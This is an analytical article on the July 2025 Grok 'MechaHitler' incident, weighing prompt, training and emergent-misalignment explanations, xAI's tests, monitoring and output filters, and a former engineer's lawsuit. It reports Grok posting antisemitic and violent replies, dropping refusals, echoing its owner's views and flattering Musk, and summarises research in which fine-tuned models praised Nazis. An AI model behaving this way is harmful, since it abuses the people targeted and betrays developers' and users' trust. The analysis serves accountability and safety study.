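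A new version of a model can also suddenly change how a chatbot behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it, according to The Irish Times.

But nobody has shown that xAI used any of the replies. Wyatt Walls only inferred from Musk's posts that xAI seemed to be fine-tuning the bot. There is better evidence that xAI tried to shape Grok's politics in training more generally. An article carried by CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI had told the people who help train Grok to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". But a bot trained to avoid both wouldn't necessarily praise Hitler, and the New York Times tests suggest that this training hadn't made the model far-right by default.

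Seventeen days passed between Musk's request and the MechaHitler posts, which is long enough to fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples but far too short to rewrite human knowledge and retrain on it. Roon said that fine-tuning a model well would normally take great care and thousands of "tasteful responses to touchy questions". The replies to Musk were neither tasteful nor carefully chosen, so a rushed attempt could have gone badly wrong. However, Musk was talking about the next model. If the "divisive facts" were used to train Grok 4, they could have affected the replies of 8 July only if the bot was already running that model.

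A person who had worked closely with Grok models suggested a different fault in the training. According to Tangermann's *Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power*, this person told The Information, a technology news site, that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that a new version on X appeared to lack some basic controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training. On this account, xAI had trained the model too little, rather than on slanted data. This would help explain why the bot stopped refusing requests for violent scenes about Will Stancil.

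It's also the only claim of a model change that comes from someone with inside experience. But the source is anonymous, had apparently moved on from that work, and may have been judging from the posts like everyone else. Lim's statement was false if xAI installed such a version with Monday's update, but it might still be accurate about that update if xAI installed the version earlier, for Musk's announcement of 4 July. An earlier installation would fit the milder trouble of that weekend, such as the Hollywood replies, but it wouldn't explain why the replies suddenly got worse on Tuesday.

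### Emergent misalignment

Training on examples that contain no hate can also make a model hateful. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported that fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it malicious in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment.

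The researchers put together 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code that hackers could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, and asked them questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned models praised the Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested poisoning an unwanted husband with antifreeze muffins. GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did.

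*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough, and the kind of assistant that would slip it to an unsuspecting user seems to have mattered. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at OpenAI similarly concluded in June 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice can strengthen an immoral or toxic persona that the model already had.

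This is conjecture in Grok's case. thezvi raised the possibility on 9 July after an X user, Arthur B, joked that xAI "must have trained the new Grok on insecure code". Arthur B thought it more likely that xAI had tried to extract a political ideology from groups of X users whom Musk follows. thezvi didn't know how much such factors had contributed but guessed that it "very much was not zero". Neither had evidence about what xAI had done.

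Emergent misalignment could also account for the Polish insults and the fantasies about Stancil, which a batch of antisemitic training examples could not. But Grok's replies followed the thread or the request much more closely than those of Betley's models. Those models gave sinister replies when a user said they were bored, whereas reporters recorded no case of Grok recommending poison to a bored user.

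Later experiments help explain how Musk's "divisive facts" could have had such an effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on false answers about harmless subjects such as mathematics, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. After training on mildly wrong mathematics answers, 4% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

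They then tried single facts from the news. For 12 facts that the model had learned well, they trained it on a false version in two ways. In one, the training examples came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other, the examples described a coherent world in which it was true. The first method made the model more misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. The misalignment seems to come from asserting something while still representing it as false.

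This research suggests that if xAI had trained Grok to insist that Michelle Obama is a man, without persuading it that this was true, the training might have changed more than that one opinion. However, the traits that grew most in the false-answer experiments were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, which aren't the same as antisemitism. And if the training examples had included Holocaust denial, they would have taught antisemitism directly, so this more elaborate explanation would be unnecessary.

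It might not take many bad examples to make a model unsafe. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic drop in GPT-4o's safety when only 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that standard tests can miss the damage. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations looked almost perfectly normal in those tests, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But misalignment appeared when they told the model to format its answers like code. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned under that instruction, against less than 0.4% without it.

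### A test of xAI's own lines

One of these experiments, by Dubiński and colleagues, is directly relevant to xAI's explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attached to every example. In this technique, called inoculation, the prompt gives the model a reason for the bad code, so it is less likely to behave badly when the prompt is absent. They trained eight models this way and then asked them general questions under various other system prompts.

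One of those prompts consisted of xAI's offence line and tone line, worded as Willison reprinted them. It produced especially high rates of misalignment in the eight models, but none in the original GPT-4.1 or in models fine-tuned on secure code.

This looks like a real example of the hypothetical comparison between Model A and Model B in the discussion of ablations. The same instructions had no effect on one model but led another to produce harmful replies, entirely because of differences in their training.

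The experiment doesn't show that xAI's model was damaged. The researchers asked general questions, such as what the model thought about women and men, so an undamaged GPT-4.1 might still have behaved worse in a thread full of neo-Nazis. They also left out the third operative line, about being engaging. Their training was contrived, and no one has suggested that xAI trained Grok to be a malicious programmer. Still, the result supports those who doubted that such mild instructions alone could corrupt a well-trained model. It also shows that a company can miss a problem in its model for some time, until an apparently harmless prompt exposes it.

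### Was the bot already running Grok 4?

Walls also suggested that xAI had quietly switched the bot to Grok 4 before announcing the model on 9 July. His main clue was a reply in which the bot, asked about contact with Jeffrey Epstein, answered as if it were Musk. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that the bot wrote “I visited Epstein’s NYC home once briefly” and said it had gone with “my ex-wife”. The article credits NBC News with noticing the post.

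Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* connected this reply with something users discovered about Grok 4 just after its launch. When they asked for its own opinion on a controversial subject, it often looked up Musk's. The Decoder reported that when a user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its reasoning. It did the same with questions about abortion and immigration, but not with one about the best type of mango. Changing "who do you" support to "who should one" support led to a longer answer with a range of sources instead of a search for Musk's views.

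Grok 4's published instructions did not include one to search for Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's views as a guide to its own. In a later statement that Willison quoted, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and therefore searched for what xAI or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company".

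Read argues that a chatbot that identifies with Musk will copy his views, and that Grok became antisemitic because Musk, in Read's opinion, is antisemitic. He offers this as speculation, and thinks a badly worded prompt and new training data probably contributed too. He acknowledges the most obvious gap in the argument, which is that Musk doesn't say that Hitler was right. He answers that a model eager for approval might not understand where Musk draws the line. Even if he is right, imitation doesn't explain why Grok went so far past that line.

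The rest of the evidence doesn't much suggest that Grok was imitating Musk either. On the Saturday before, it had blamed deaths in the Texas floods on Musk's and Trump's cuts to the weather services. Many of Tuesday's replies copied the users in the thread, and nobody has produced a search log showing that Grok consulted Musk's posts before praising Hitler.

The Epstein reply also has a simpler possible explanation. If the bot's search returned a statement in which Musk described the visit in the first person, a model that tends to copy its sources might have repeated it without changing "I" to "he". Grok 3 could make this kind of retrieval error too.

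Press reports attribute the antisemitic posts to Grok 3. CBS News does so explicitly, and Czopek writes that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. Neither explains how it knew which model the bot was using, and both may have inferred it from the launch date, so they can't rule out a quiet early release. The stronger evidence against Walls is that Grok 4 didn't repeat the outpouring of 8 July after xAI openly released it. If Grok 4 was already answering that day, it apparently wouldn't have behaved as it did without the appended instructions or some other part of the day's set-up.

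xAI could settle this by saying which version of the model produced each reply. It didn't do so in its July explanation. At the time, it also hadn't published system cards, The Decoder noted. These are technical documents that describe a model's training and test results, and OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish them.

### Why the private chat behaved normally

The best evidence that the underlying model was not damaged is still thezvi's report that only the public bot was affected. If the private chat used the same model, and that model had become hateful in general, the private chat should have given hateful replies too.

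This is a strong argument, but it rests on an absence of reports, and nobody else sees a private conversation unless the user shares it. Still, thousands of people were trying to get Grok to say something outrageous, and they would have had good reason to share a MechaHitler reply from the app, so it's unlikely that many such replies went unnoticed.

The comparison fails if the bot and the private chat were running different models. The Information's source mentioned a new version "released on X", and Walls's theory would also fit if xAI had changed the model only for the public bot. In either case, the private chat would have behaved normally because it still ran the older model. xAI said the underlying model was not involved, which contradicts this, but outsiders can't check that statement.

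A single model could have had a hidden weakness that the private chat never triggered. In Dubiński and colleagues' research on conditional misalignment, models often gave normal answers until a prompt contained the right cue, and two of xAI's operative lines turned out to be such a cue. The private chat lacked the appended block and usually had no hostile thread. Its good behaviour is therefore strong evidence that the model was not malicious in every setting, but only weak evidence that it would not become malicious in the public bot's circumstances.

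Such a weakness would be consistent with nearly everything xAI has claimed about the update, but the model would still have been one cause of the replies.

### "Garbage" in the foundation model

Musk came close to saying this on the day of xAI's apology, when he blamed "garbage" in the foundation model for his failure to fix Grok through its prompt. According to Maginative, he said xAI's next foundation model, V7, should be much better.

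Musk's remark fits poorly with xAI's statement, which had just said the model was not to blame. If a careful prompt could not keep Grok from behaving like MechaHitler, deleting three bad lines from the prompt would not fully fix the problem. And if V7 was going to help, some of the problem must have been in the model it would replace.

Musk probably used "garbage" to mean mainly left-wing material rather than Nazi material. In June he had complained of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data, objecting that Grok repeated what the established media said, and had proposed to fix it with "divisive facts". On 13 July, the day after his remark about the foundation model, he wrote that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense, with little in between. So he seems to have been explaining why Grok kept returning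 to the left, with MechaHitler the result of his pushing it the other way.

On that reading, the remark doesn't contradict xAI's account of Monday's update or show whether anyone had retrained the model. Musk was describing a model that moved from one extreme to the other when its instructions changed, and he couldn't find a stable position in between. He was probably working with Grok 4 by then, so his difficulties may not have been the same as Grok 3's on 8 July. xAI did find fault with Grok 4 itself. The day after Musk's complaint, it promised "a fix to the underlying model" in a comment in its published prompt, but the problem in that case was that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions.

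## Was it an accident, or did it follow from how Musk wanted Grok to answer?

Musk had been trying for months to get different political answers out of Grok, so when it praised Hitler, many critics concluded that he had got what he asked for. xAI called it a bug. Critics tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **xAI meant Grok to post things like this.** The evidence would be an instruction or internal message asking for such replies, or test results showing that xAI had seen them and gone ahead.
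- **xAI meant to make Grok less "politically correct", and the replies were a foreseeable result.** This needs evidence of the aim, of a causal link between the aim and the replies, and of what xAI had reason to expect beforehand.
- **The replies came from a slip unrelated to that aim.** The record of Monday's code change could show that it had a routine purpose. But the old instructions would also have to be unrelated to the aim, because a company can accidentally release something that it made on purpose.

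### Musk's complaints about Grok's politics

In December 2022, before Grok existed, Musk told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training AI to be "woke" was deadly. A few months later he promised a chatbot called TruthGPT, which became Grok. Read recounts this history, including Musk's post at Grok's launch that the chatbot was "based" and loved sarcasm, and that he had no idea who could have guided it that way.

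Grok disappointed Musk. In May 2025, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that Grok often contradicted him, for example on immigration and transgender issues.

In mid-June, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) treats the aftermath as the apparent trigger for the July update. A user asked Grok about political violence, and it answered that right-wing attacks accounted for most of the deadly incidents, though it said biased reporting might distort the picture. On 17 June Musk called the answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. When another user asked whether Grok agreed with Musk, Grok did not fully agree, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to Fix Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025).

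Gold's *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* pointed out that Grok had cited government data, including figures from the Department of Homeland Security, and NPR reported that Grok's answer was correct. Within days Musk promised an update that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and asked users for "divisive facts". On 4 July he announced the improved Grok, and two days later xAI told the bot to assume that the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

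Musk kept complaining about Grok after the Hitler posts. According to *MechaHitler: Anatomy of an AI Meltdown*, a video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Grok told a user on about 9 or 10 July that Trump and misinformation could be seen as threats to Western civilisation, and Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it in the morning. xAI's prompt edit about distrusting the mainstream media followed on 11 July.

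The Decoder, summarising the New York Times analysis, reports that changes to Grok often followed Musk's feedback directly. This is strong evidence that xAI wanted Grok to answer political questions differently and that Musk's complaints determined how. It doesn't show that he ordered any particular wording, although he said on 12 July that he had spent several hours working on the prompt himself.

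### Who wrote "maximally based"?

xAI did, as far as anyone knows. The company has never suggested that the appended instructions came from a hacker or a disloyal employee. Somebody there once wanted a bot that was "maximally based" and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", whether it last ran that way in 2024 or a month before the incident.

The wording of the appended block is also close to Musk's idea of Grok. Read, apparently writing before xAI published the block, described the chatbot Musk wanted as witty, rebellious, "maximally truth-seeking" and "unafraid to offend". He argued that people of Musk's generation tend to treat truth, humour and transgression as much the same thing. The block combines instructions for all three.

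So even if everything xAI said about the code is true, the replies were related to how Musk wanted Grok to answer. The coding error may have been routine, but the instructions it activated were a version of what he had been asking for since before Grok existed.

xAI's reason for withdrawing that text matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours calls it a "shelved version" of the prompt that was never supposed to be released, but xAI called it "deprecated", which suggests that it was once in use. If xAI dropped the lines because the bot became abusive, the company knew the danger and still left them where an update could restore them. But xAI had some reason to think the lines harmless if they had run for months without trouble. It may also have withdrawn them only because someone wrote a newer prompt.

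### The February and May explanations

In July, xAI had to explain an embarrassing prompt for the third time in five months. The February episode began when users got Grok to say that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder and the company's chief engineer, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to 80,000 Hours, xAI first tried to prevent such answers through the system prompt, but users still got similar ones with a little prodding.

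Two days later, Grok received a further instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (quoted in Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*, 2025).

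Euronews (2025) confirmed part of this account, reporting that the instruction was gone and that Grok was again naming Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. But the employee's edit looks less like a departure from company practice given the edit before it. xAI had just used the prompt to stop Grok from saying something damaging about Musk and Trump, and the employee then used it to block a different damaging statement about them.

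On 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. More than a day later, xAI said that someone had bypassed its code review and made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Platformer observed that Musk often posts about the persecution of white South Africans, and did so several times the day after the incident. xAI did not name the person responsible. Gruber (2025), of the technology blog Daring Fireball, complained about the statement's passive voice and doubted that the public would ever find out who it was.

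| 2025 | What the instructions told Grok | How they got there, according to xAI | Connection with Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | A new employee acted without asking | Protected him from criticism |
| May | Give a set response on a political topic | Someone bypassed code review | A subject he often posts about |
| July | Be "based", match a post's tone, don't fear giving offence | An update ran old code | An attitude he had long wanted |

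### What a run of such explanations is worth

"Three (escalating) times is enemy action," thezvi wrote on 9 July, before xAI had given its third explanation. The suspicion is reasonable, because random mistakes in a prompt would sometimes favour Musk's opponents or concern something neutral, like date formats. All three changes moved the bot towards his interests or tastes.

But journalists and X users look hardest for edits that favour Musk, and a mistake in date formats would not have caused a scandal. Employees who know what annoys Musk may also try to fix it without being told, which is what Babuschkin described when he said that the employee had "thought it would help". In that case, the company's culture would be a cause, and there would be no message from Musk to find.

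The July case also differs from those in February and May, when the instructions named the subject and told Grok how to treat it. Somebody must have wanted roughly the output those instructions produced. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, discussed several possible causes of the May replies. One was that xAI had amplified the concept inside the model, and he said of this that "one doesn't do that by accident". The July instructions asked for an attitude, and the subject came from the thread Grok was replying to, so we can't infer from them that somebody wanted the output.

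The earlier incidents are better evidence of what xAI knew. By July, it had seen a short addition to the prompt cause international embarrassment within hours. Even if its explanations of the February and May incidents were true, it could no longer treat another one as a remote possibility.

### The argument that the design led to the result

In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that the only way to move Grok to the right was to get it to "buy into conspiracy theories", many of them antisemitic. His argument doesn't depend on any secret order. He says language models usually summarise informed opinion fairly well, and that much of what Musk regards as political correctness is just a reasonable description of reality. As an example, he asked Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and its AI summaries gave the answers most experts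 would give, which he says Republicans reject.

The June exchange supports Krugman's argument better than his own examples do. Grok's answer about political violence was right, and it rested on government figures and news reports. To get a different answer, xAI had to make Grok rely less on such sources, and a bot that relies on them less about shootings may also rely on them less about Jews. In Sunday's edit, xAI told Grok to assume that the media was biased. Grok's Hollywood replies of 5 July, which presented a conspiracy theory as a substantiated finding, look like what Krugman describes, but they came a day before that edit.

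Krugman goes too far, though, when he writes that there seems to be no way to make an AI friendly to Trump's movement "without also making it vile and insane". In the Times tests, Grok's answers moved right mostly on ordinary matters such as government and the economy. xAI also restored the permission to be politically incorrect in mid-July, and no outbreak on that scale followed. The lines xAI blamed were about how Grok should talk, not which facts it should treat as true, so the mechanism Krugman describes fits the weekend's replies better than Tuesday's.

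Jezebel's *Grok's Nazi Turn Was a Feature, Not a Bug* starts with Musk's changes to the platform. After buying Twitter in 2022, he cut content moderation and brought back far-right accounts, and his company then built a bot that draws on what people post there. Musk therefore controlled both the bot and the rules for the material it used. xAI's account supports this argument, since it says the bot reflected extremist posts on X, which were there partly because of Musk's decisions.

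Jezebel goes further and says that tools like Grok are doing "exactly what they've been built to do", which is to spread the ideology of those in power. If so, Grok had done this poorly for months on the same platform, contradicting Musk so often that he complained in public. Jezebel's argument explains why there was so much hateful material for Grok to copy, but only something like Monday's update can explain why the replies appeared when they did. The article doesn't discuss that update and responds only to the earlier claim that users had manipulated the bot.

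### Could xAI have seen it coming?

The answer depends on whether the question is about Grok recommending Hitler or about offensive replies in general. Few people predicted that a leading chatbot would recommend Hitler, and even thezvi, who had "very low expectations for xAI", was surprised. A scandal of some kind over offensive replies was much easier to predict. In May, Riedl told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with others. In June, Gold reported that experts were worried about Musk remaking Grok in his own image. 80,000 Hours calls the pile-on by trolls "utterly predictable" after Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

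xAI also had first-hand knowledge. By February it was offering an "Unhinged Mode", whose answers, according to the company's own FAQ page, were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". So it knew that Grok would be offensive when asked. In that mode, however, users had chosen to be insulted, whereas the reply bot answered in public, often about people who had chosen nothing of the kind. Will Stancil, one of them, said of Musk that "he decided to take the seat belts off", as quoted by Harwell and Tiku, in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*.

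By xAI's account, nobody there knew on Monday night that the instructions were running, so nobody could have foreseen their effects then. The charge that the replies were foreseeable therefore applies to xAI's earlier choices to write the instructions, keep them in the code and edit the prompt on Sunday. The Sunday edit is the clearest of these because xAI made it openly, but its part in Tuesday's replies is the least certain.

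### Did anyone want these replies?

thezvi reproduces an argument about this. James Medlock, an X user, called the episode a success at alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers want), because Grok had given an "unvarnished reflection of Elon's views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, found that "over-cynical". He said the replies served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions and had alienated powerful people. thezvi agreed with Yudkowsky. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, likewise thought it unlikely that even Musk would tell his AI to be more like Hitler.

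Both sides are guessing at a motive. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the antisemitic replies were unintended. The published and appended instructions contain no request to praise Hitler, and neither do the leaked messages. Grok also wrote obscene posts that day about Linda Yaccarino, then the chief executive of X, which Musk is unlikely to have wanted the day before a product launch.

xAI's defenders can point to three further facts, which are not equally strong. The best is that the company had withdrawn the instructions. If that is true, nobody decided to run them on 8 July. But withdrawing a text isn't the same as giving up its purpose, and on Sunday xAI had deliberately published a new line with a similar one.

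xAI also switched the bot off and apologised. Almost any company would have done so by then, even one that had wanted a milder version of the same behaviour, so this is weak evidence of what xAI had intended. Its later changes to the prompt are stronger evidence, because xAI removed the lines it blamed but kept its broader aim for how Grok should answer. The Decoder reports that the repaired prompt still told Grok not to simply echo consensus views and to assume bias in the media, and now on X as well.

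Musk's remark that it was hard to avoid both MechaHitler and a left-wing bot is evidence that he didn't want MechaHitler. He also came close to admitting Krugman's weaker point, that pushing Grok away from the left brought it nearer to something much worse. But he made the remark after the event, so it can't show what he expected beforehand.

Outsiders could test much of this if they had the history of the old block, with dates and reasons for each change. In May, DiResta called for companies to make their system prompts visible "with versioning", meaning a record of successive versions, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. She wondered whether xAI's new GitHub page would turn out to be "transparency theater", and the page has no history for the eleven instructions that mattered most in July.

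## Why did xAI's checks not stop it, and did the fixes hold?

Even if nobody at xAI wanted the replies of 8 July, the company let Grok publish them for most of a day. Accidentally restoring old instructions to a prompt is an ordinary software fault. It became an international scandal because no test caught it before release and nothing screened Grok's replies before they were posted.

### The tests xAI described

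In its July thread, xAI said that it tests a new model in two stages before the reply bot uses it. It first evaluates the model alone for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then tests the model with the bot's system prompt and tools against "the distribution of personas on X", presumably simulated users who resemble the real ones. This second stage includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

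Both stages begin when xAI has a new version of the model, but by xAI's account, Monday's update changed only the software that feeds input to the model. xAI also claimed more broadly that it runs evaluations and tests "before releasing changes to @grok", which would cover Monday's update. It has never said whether it skipped those tests this time or ran them and saw nothing wrong.

Either is plausible. Engineers who change supporting code often check only that the code still does its own job, such as putting the right posts in the right order. A test of the bot's behaviour can also miss this kind of fault. For example, a test might take the system prompt from the file where xAI keeps it, add some sample posts and send everything to the model. The obsolete code would never run, so the model would receive a different prompt from the one it gets in the live bot.

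Even a test that used the live software might have missed the problem. The appended lines were instructions to match a thread's tone, so the bot would mostly have given friendly replies in friendly threads. If the test threads resembled X as a whole, few would have been hostile enough to show the problem. If the share were one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, a random sample of 500 threads would have about a 61% chance of containing none. Red-teamers would probably have found the problem sooner, because they deliberately try to provoke bad replies, but xAI mentioned red-teaming only for new models.

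Before a release, a program can print the full text the model will receive and compare it with the text from the previous version. This check would have been much easier because it requires no judgement about behaviour. Eleven extra instructions would have stood out in the comparison, however harmless they looked.

After the "white genocide" posts in May, xAI had promised measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt, and constant monitoring to respond faster when its automated systems missed something. But in July the text came in through code, so restricting changes to the prompt file would not have kept it out. In February, users had spotted a bad instruction and xAI had reverted it, which Babuschkin took as proof that "the system is working as it should", according to Fortune (2025). Public scrutiny didn't help in July because users couldn't spot an instruction that xAI hadn't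 published.

### From "the morning" to 3:13 PM

xAI said that technical staff monitor the bot and that feedback from X users is "a significant help". It didn't mention an automatic alarm. The update went live at about 11 PM in California, which was 8 AM in Warsaw, so Europeans had the altered bot for most of a working day while xAI's Californian staff were presumably asleep.

xAI noticed the replies "on the morning of July 8" and, it said, began investigating immediately. It disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM. Even if staff noticed the problem just before noon, the bot kept running for more than three hours afterwards. If they noticed at 8 AM, it ran for more than seven.

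When a live system misbehaves soon after an update, engineers commonly undo the update first and look for the cause later. xAI may not have connected the replies with an update that nobody expected to change the prompt. It deleted the published line that evening, which suggests that staff still suspected other instructions. But xAI could have switched the bot off without knowing the cause. When it did switch the bot off, it cited "increased abusive usage", which sounds as if it was reacting to the growing number of provocateurs and might have left the bot running without them.

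### A filter on the finished replies

A filter on outgoing posts checks each reply after the model writes it and before the account publishes it. Typically it is a smaller model that scores text for hate or threats and blocks anything above a set level. It scores only the reply, so a sentence recommending Hitler gets the same score whether it came from an old instruction, a neo-Nazi's post or a badly trained model.

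Such a filter would have missed some of what Grok posted. "Every damn time" contains no slur, and the filter could not have blocked every mention of Hitler, because people use Grok for fact-checking. But the answer about camps and the violent scenes about Will Stancil should have been easy to catch. xAI would also have seen a sudden jump in blocked replies late on Monday night, a sign that something had changed.

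PolitiFact reported that after the shutdown, xAI promised to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This implies that until then, xAI either had no such filter on the bot's text or had one that let these replies through.

xAI does accept that one safeguard is not enough, at least for other dangers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, describes "redundant layers of safeguards" against malicious use, placed so as to block the critical steps in major risk scenarios. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, keeps that approach and refers to outside standards, including red-teaming protocols from an industry group. On 8 July the reply bot could have used a second layer of that kind.

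### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company had been neglecting safety long before July 2025. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. His account comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers wrote to win the case, and no court is known to have upheld its allegations.

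Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had around thirty employees, after working at Amazon and at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. He says he built the platform that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models, and that xAI promoted him that December to lead its research tools. If so, he knew a lot about how xAI tested its models. He doesn't claim to have worked on the reply bot's software or to have seen Monday's update.

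Kim alleges that he began complaining in December 2024 that safety work had too few resources. In June 2025 he and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. Kim says that early results showed biases that required better training, and that he warned his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. He accuses Ba of saying that "AI safety is useless" and of resisting guardrails for Grok 4 around its launch.

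Kim agrees with xAI that instructions caused the July replies but, unlike xAI, says they served a purpose. He blames "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models, and says xAI used them instead of fixing the bias itself. He doesn't identify the instructions, say who wrote them or explain how he knows. His description fits Sunday's edit about media bias better than a block of text that xAI had supposedly abandoned. He also refers to Grok 4, although press reports attribute the replies to Grok 3. This could be a sign that xAI had already switched models, or just imprecise wording.

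The warnings Kim describes don't closely match the failure either. They were about racial bias and about Grok helping people make bombs or biological weapons. Better training against bias might have made the model less likely to write antisemitic replies, but stronger tests for weapons advice would not have.

Kim says he moved to the safety team full time after the July replies and found that the newest Grok model consistently treated some racial groups worse than others, which he traced to its original training. He alleges that he sent a written report to the legal department in or around August, and that at some point he presented his findings to its head, Lily Lim. In August, Lim told Congress that the fault lay in the layer connecting the bot to X. The order of these events isn't clear, and Kim's allegation wouldn't necessarily make her statement false. But it bears directly on the question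 she left unanswered, whether the posts reflected something already in the model.

Ba dismissed Kim on 15 September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his work to the company's leaders. Kim calls this retaliation, and says that Hendrycks objected and that most of the safety team later left. He does not blame Musk for the dismissal, saying that Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him.

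xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The same report mentions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had named Kim its president the week before. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted two days after the filing that no court had tested the claims. Whether the case has moved since then is unclear. If it reaches the stage at which each side must hand over documents, the records of Monday's update might finally come out, and they would be worth more than anything in the complaint.

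### What xAI said it had fixed

xAI announced its remedies in three instalments. Most of them deal with the fault it had diagnosed.

| Announced (2025) | Fix | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Block hate speech before the bot posts it | Hateful replies from any cause |
| 12 July | Delete the appended instructions and the obsolete code | A return of the same block |
| 12 July | Reorganise the software around the bot | Similar accidents with other old code |
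| 12 July | Test the whole system again, using the threads that went wrong | The same replies in the same threads |
| 12 July | Add monitoring tools and pre-release checks | Untested changes and slow detection |
| 12 July | Publish the bot's new prompt | Little directly, though outsiders can spot bad instructions |
| 15 July | Tell Grok 4 not to trust X or the web about itself | Grok adopting a name or views from posts about it |

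The Decoder reports that xAI called the failure an isolated incident. Deleting the three old lines should have ended the problem if they were its only cause, but if they had only exposed a weakness, we'd expect related failures later without them.

### Grok 4's surname

The next failure came almost immediately, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname and its web search turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI acknowledged this on 15 July in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. The failure occurred even though the appended instructions were gone and the model was new. It also didn't require a hostile thread, since the question was innocent.

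This was a much smaller failure than the one on 8 July. Grok was answering a factual question about itself incorrectly, not taunting anyone, but it had again based its description of itself on strangers' posts.

xAI's fix was another instruction. It told Grok 4 to trust its own knowledge about its identity, behaviour and preferences, and to avoid searching X or the web when a question concerned them. Willison noticed that xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get Grok to search by requesting it.

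### Flattery in November 2025

In November 2025 the bot began praising Musk to an absurd degree. It rated him a greater genius than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus Christ, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the technology site Futurism. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning requests designed to make a model misbehave.

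Musk had said much the same in July, and this explanation again leaves out why this chatbot complied. Users comparing Musk with Jesus were probably hoping for a ridiculous answer, which fits his account. But Grok 4 often looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion, so the model may have tended to favour its owner and needed little prompting. xAI's July instruction not to take opinions from Musk wouldn't have prevented this, because a model can praise someone without adopting his opinions.

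### Offensive posts in 2026

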